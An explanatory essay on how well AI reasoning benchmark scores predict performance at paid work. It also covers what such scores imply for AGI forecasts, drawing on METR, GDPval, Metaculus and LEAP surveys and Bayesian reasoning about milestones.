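Training on reasoning can help with other tasks, especially ones that have checkable answers. But it helps some tasks more than others, and can hurt performance on some. When Yang and colleagues took a model trained on science and trained it on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 percent. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that the effect depended strongly on the training subject, and proposed choosing subjects partly by how much each one helps the rest. The leading companies train much larger models than these on many subjects at once, and outsiders can't separate the effects of each subject.

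### From test scores to paid work

Three measures are meant to assess work more directly than an exam does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, uses individual pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture and product design. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work.

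GPT-5, released in August 2025, took all three, and its results differed widely:

| Measure | GPT-5's result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AIME mathematics contest | 95 percent of answers right |
| METR time horizon | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GDPval | As good as the expert's work or better about 40 percent of the time |
| Remote Labor Index | 1.7 percent of projects acceptable |

The results in the last two rows differ widely, though both cover professional work. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, and many required them to produce video, sound or three-dimensional models and check that everything fitted together. Common reasons for rejecting the AI's work were poor quality, missing parts and files that didn't open. An AI that reasoned better might have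 noticed the missing parts, but better reasoning won't help it fix an animation if it can't see that the animation looks wrong.

These figures are from 2025, and models have improved much since. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professionals on GDPval 83 percent of the time. In February, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours. MirrorCode, a newer benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, lets models spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch. The best model had scored 56 percent by July, according to Epoch AI. The AIME could barely measure any of this improvement, because GPT-5 had already scored 95 percent on it.

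Reasoning scores give some information about such work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to predict METR's time horizons from one benchmark at a time. The typical benchmark accounted for 62 percent of the variance, less than the combined index did. However, each benchmark shared at most 13 models with METR's list, and release dates inflate the relationship because newer models tend to do better on both measures. Epoch AI notes that METR's measure and FrontierMath correlate highly over the years for this reason, although current models differ on them. Comparing models of about the same age is fairer.

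### GPT-6 Astra and its rivals

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lets readers compare the model's reasoning with its other abilities. FrontierMath Tier 4 tests research-level mathematics. OSWorld 2.0 tests the use of ordinary computer programs and gives partial credit. OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam under computer use and AutomationBench under professional work.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
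|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | Not given | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 48.7% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 17.4% | 26.9% |

Astra leads on all four tests, as one would expect if skill at reasoning came with other abilities. But Opus 5 is the worst of the four models at mathematics and second on every other test, while Fable 5 is second at mathematics and last on the two other tests for which it has a score. The table leaves out Claude Fable 5.1 because OpenAI gives only two of its four scores. Small differences don't mean much, since one problem on FrontierMath Tier 4 is worth 2.4 points and OpenAI didn't run every test on its rivals' models itself. Still, the reversal between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is too consistent to dismiss. Among models of the same generation, the mathematics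 score is a poor guide to which will be better at work.

Astra's scores look very uneven, ranging from 41.4 to 97.6 percent. Some of that unevenness comes from the tests, since a lower score may reflect a harder test rather than a weaker ability. Compared with people, however, the gap is probably larger than the percentages suggest. Hardly anyone could solve most of FrontierMath Tier 4, whereas millions of office workers routinely update customer records and fill in online forms, the kind of computer work for which OpenAI advertises Astra.

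Astra's gains over Sol were also uneven. It more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, but on LifeSciBench, a biology test, the score rose only from 59.9 to 60.3 percent. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so the improvement in office work may not have come from better reasoning. Sol was an even odder case, because it solved a famous open problem in mathematics but scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's games with the standard harness.

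A new model that breaks a reasoning record is probably better than last year's models at most things people do with text and code. But the record alone isn't enough reason to assume that the model is better at office work than a rival released the same month, or that it has gained an ability its developers didn't work on.

### What lags behind

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI makes the gaps clearer because it scores reasoning and nine other abilities separately, each out of 10 points.

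| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5 still scored zero on memory storage but gained points on the other three. Reasoning rose by 7 points, while the scores for three abilities, including both kinds of long-term memory, didn't change. If better reasoning improved the other abilities, those three scores would probably have risen at least a little. Hearing rose by 6 points, but most of that gain must have come from training on sound, because a model can't learn to recognise speech by reasoning.

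Google DeepMind proposed a similar scheme in March 2026, with Shane Legg among its contributors. As Kahn describes it, the scheme covers ten faculties, including reasoning, perception, attention, learning, memory and social cognition. To count as AGI, a system would have to do at least as well as the median adult on every one, so excellent reasoning couldn't make up for poor memory. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would reach the median on all of them (0.5^10). Human abilities correlate, so the real share is higher, but most adults would still fail. Chen and colleagues would object, with some reason, that this standard demands more of a machine than of a person.

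Google DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks cover worst: learning, attention, social cognition, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-control. Reasoning isn't among them, so researchers know most about the abilities in which models are strongest. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. GPT-5's 57 percent is certainly out of date as a description of the best models, but Astra's scores on mathematics and games don't show by how much.

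Long-term memory and learning on the job are closely connected. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday usually remembers it on Tuesday, and after a year is much better at the job. A model starts each session with the abilities it had when its training ended, unless somebody gives it notes. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes during a long task and search its earlier work. This should help a lot, as notes did for the winning systems in ARC Prize's competition. But anything that isn't recorded is still lost, and Astra has to read its notes before it can use them.

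Models can also be worse at seeing and keeping track of things than at reasoning with text. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. The models could see every earlier move, so they didn't have to remember anything. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.99 when the same information also came as text, while people did well either way.

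Reliability is harder to see in ordinary scores, because an average doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the easy picture version of the box test three times and averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so its results on the same task ranged from poor to fairly good. METR's figures show the same weakness. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but it succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes or less.

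Newer models are more dependable, but they still sometimes fail at tasks they are able to do. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2 percent of the tasks with four attempts at each and 88.0 percent with one. This difference matters when a company uses a model for work that must be right the first time, such as paying invoices.

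## What reasoning scores say about when general intelligence will arrive

Forecasters consider record scores on reasoning tests when they estimate when AGI will arrive, although a model that sets a record may still be unreliable at tasks such as paying invoices. A record deserves less weight if a machine was likely to set it even with AGI still far away.

### How much a milestone should change a forecast

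Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving within ten years. She also thinks that if AGI is that close, there is a 90 percent chance that a machine will pass a certain reasoning test this year. If a machine does pass, Bayes' rule gives her new forecast:

P(AGI | pass) = P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) ÷ P(pass)

To work out P(pass), she also needs the chance that a machine passes this year if AGI is more than ten years away. Suppose she puts that at 60 percent. Out of 1,000 possible futures, AGI arrives within ten years in 300, and a machine passes the test in 270 of those. A machine also passes in 420 of the other 700. AGI therefore arrives within ten years in 270 of the 690 futures with a pass, so a pass raises her forecast from 30 to 39 percent. If she had put the chance at 10 percent, a machine would pass in only 70 of the 700, and a pass would raise her forecast to 270 ÷ 340,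 or 79 percent.

The same passing result raises one forecast by 9 percentage points and the other by 49. Someone who thinks a machine can't reason well without most of general intelligence would put the figure near 10 percent, while someone who thinks developers can train a model to pass almost any test would put it at 60 percent or more. Most arguments about what a new record means for AGI are disagreements about this figure.

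Under Bayes' rule, a sceptic who would lower the forecast after a failure must also raise it after a pass, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the original. With the 60 percent figure, a failure would have lowered the forecast from 30 to about 10 percent.

A surprising result doesn't always change a forecast much. A forecaster might start with a 30 percent chance that AGI is close, then see a model pass a reasoning test. If a pass had a 3 percent chance with AGI close and a 1 percent chance otherwise, the forecast rises to 56 percent. If it had a 1 percent chance either way, the forecast stays at 30 percent, however surprising the pass was.

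Forecasts written down before a machine passes a test help counter the temptation to decide afterward that it was always going to pass.

### A question with fixed criteria

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* in January 2020. One system has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | Has a system met it by late 2026? |
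|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Arguably |
| Score at least 90 percent on a hard set of Winograd schemas | Very probably |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | The score yes, the training rule probably not |
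| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Not shown |

The system must also be unified, so a chatbot with a separate game-playing program attached wouldn't qualify. A bettor on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited this rule and *Montezuma's Revenge* as the reasons for betting against it.

The question is still open. The median date on Metaculus was October 2026 when 1,581 people had entered forecasts, April 2027 with 1,675 forecasters, and June 2028 with about 1,700. In the second half of 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median was September 2027. That is almost a year later than the first date, although models improved greatly in the meantime.

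The forecasts are about four particular conditions rather than AI's general ability, and some of those conditions are out of date. One refers to the Loebner Prize, which held its last contest in 2019. Another allows no more than ten SAT exams in the training data. That limit made sense when researchers assembled small training sets by hand, but developers now train on much of the public internet and seldom disclose what they used. GPT-6 Astra's record on unfamiliar games suggests that it might manage *Montezuma's Revenge*, though that game demands quick timing. Somebody would have to run the experiment, so the median date partly reflects when forecasters expect that to happen.

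The conditions can also be too easy, because a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most office jobs. Metaculus can't fix either problem by rewriting the question, because people have been making forecasts based on the original wording for nearly seven years.

An alternative to fixed criteria is to let people judge whether AGI has arrived. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks its members to predict when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists under a written definition. This approach doesn't depend on a defunct contest or an old video game, but members could apply the definition more strictly as machines improve, which fixed criteria are supposed to prevent.

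### What experts and forecasters expect

Some of the largest changes in AGI forecasts came before the first reasoning models. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2060, and it fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two. Metaculus has a second, harder question about a fully general AI system, which requires robotic skills such as assembling a model car. The Decoder reported that the median forecast on that question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year, well before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

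Forecasts on that harder question changed much less afterwards. The median forecast was September 2032 in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, and November 2030 later that year. Perhaps forecasters had already expected machines to learn to reason, which would make the event a milestone of the 60 percent kind.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
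| The same survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| 421 readers of AI Digest and others it recruited online | For its 2025 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | A commercial system outperforms professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
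| About 1,900 Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | One system passes a demanding Turing test, assembles a model car and shows wide expertise | 2030 |

The first two rows are a reason to be wary of any single date. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the two answers are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time firms need to deploy the machines. But deployment shouldn't have made much difference, because VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the survey asked when occupations would become fully automatable.

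80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports another oddity in the same survey. The median estimates were a 25 percent chance that machines would beat people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5 percent chance that they could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Both can't be right, because "every task" includes the tasks that make up AI research. Respondents know a great deal about AI, but few seem to have checked their own answers for consistency.

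In a survey for a report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question gave no date, so the result doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive, though people often quote it as a forecast. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether training models to reason counted as a current approach.

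LEAP's wording is more careful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An ordinary person could not meet this standard in even one occupation.

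The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The same method gives 20 percent by 2039. Headlines that report "AGI by 2050" therefore make the experts sound more confident than they were. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions, gave a slightly earlier date.

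The samples matter as much as the wording. People who forecast AI on Metaculus or subscribe to an AI newsletter probably expect more from AI than most people do. But definitions and samples don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Nobody can settle such disagreements by comparing track records on AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has been confirmed yet.

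### The record on reasoning benchmarks

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked, and many have been too low. In August 2021, when the best model scored 7 percent on the MATH competition problems, forecasters expected 52 percent by 2025. A Google model scored 50.3 percent in 2022, according to *AI forecasting one year in*.

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages), but the superforecasters had underestimated it more. This may be because they habitually expect little change, an approach that works well for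 forecasting politics.

AI Digest's forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
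| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 scored 24 percent around the time the survey opened, which made 40 percent much easier for some of the forecasters to guess.

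AI again improved faster in 2026 than forecasters had predicted. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI forecasts, had predicted in 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel expected. The score had reached 94 percent by September, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He hadn't known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated how much progress a small gain on a hard test can represent.

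Ajeya Cotra, who came third among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, also underestimated progress. Her January forecast for the length of software tasks that models could handle looked clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### The Millennium problems

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top journals, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a famous open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, three months after o1 came out, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, Todd reports. The first reasoning models evidently hadn't led researchers to expect a solution any sooner.

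The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were less pessimistic. Their median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about a 6 percent chance each year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)). Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Few people had predicted such rapid success. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

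In their 2023 answers, researchers expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2047, three years before they expected a machine to solve a Millennium problem. Anyone who believed that should have put the chance of such a proof without AGI close to zero. By Bayes' rule, the proof should now lead them to the strange conclusion that AGI has arrived or is about to.

Few people have drawn that conclusion, which is understandable because the proof is also evidence that researchers were wrong about how closely mathematics depends on other abilities, just as Deep Blue was evidence that they had been wrong about chess. A forecaster can reasonably revise both that belief and the expected date of AGI, but it would be unreasonable to leave the date exactly where it was. LEAP's median of 2050 doesn't show how its members responded to the proof, because they gave their answers six months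 before it.

### Being right about benchmarks and wrong about the world

AI Digest's forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but expected about half the revenue the companies went on to earn. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the error. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. These are medians for the whole group, so they don't show whether the individuals who did best on benchmarks also did best on the other questions.

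The errors were not all in the same direction. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So even a forecaster who predicted the test scores perfectly would still have had to guess whether customers would pay for AI, firms would reorganise around it and voters would care about it.

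Bold predictions about jobs have done badly. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five well-known predictions. Only the prediction that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four that failed included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample, but they fit the view that test scores are easier to predict than their consequences.

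### Do trends in test scores say anything about dates?

Sceptics argue that rapidly rising scores on a test show only that machines are getting better at what the test measures. DeepMind's AlphaGo went from beating amateurs to beating the best Go players within a few years, and few people now think that extrapolating its rating would have predicted when AGI would arrive.

AI Digest's survey gives this argument some support. People who expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030 were no better at predicting benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks reveal. If both views predict the same scores, the scores can't show which is right.

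Extending the trend is also difficult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2026) estimates that better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. If the true figure could be anywhere from five to twenty, total growth after five years would be somewhere between 3,000-fold and 3.2 million-fold. No one knows exactly how computing power translates into ability, either. The paper concludes that a median date "may not be very informative for decision-making".

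In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected general intelligence early generally forecast somewhat higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath, so fast progress on benchmarks is weak evidence for their view. A plateau in 2025 or 2026 would have been evidence against it, but no plateau came. According to Todd, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed described in *AI 2027*, which many readers had dismissed as science fiction.

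Models have improved at workplace tasks as well as on tests. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of models' performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70 percent in summer 2025. Abilities rose steadily across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps limited to a few kinds.

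This answers the comparison with AlphaGo, which improved only at Go. It is weaker evidence that general intelligence will arrive early. Mertens and colleagues expect models to reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues, but they count work of "minimally sufficient quality" as success. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform professionals who are better than nine in ten of their colleagues.

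A more useful test for predicting when AGI will arrive would be one on which people like Lifland and Erdil expect clearly different results. One candidate is to have a model take over a bookkeeper's job for six months and see whether it learns how the firm works and makes fewer mistakes in the last month than in the first. They would be more likely to disagree about that than about another set of hard mathematics problems, which both now expect models to solve.
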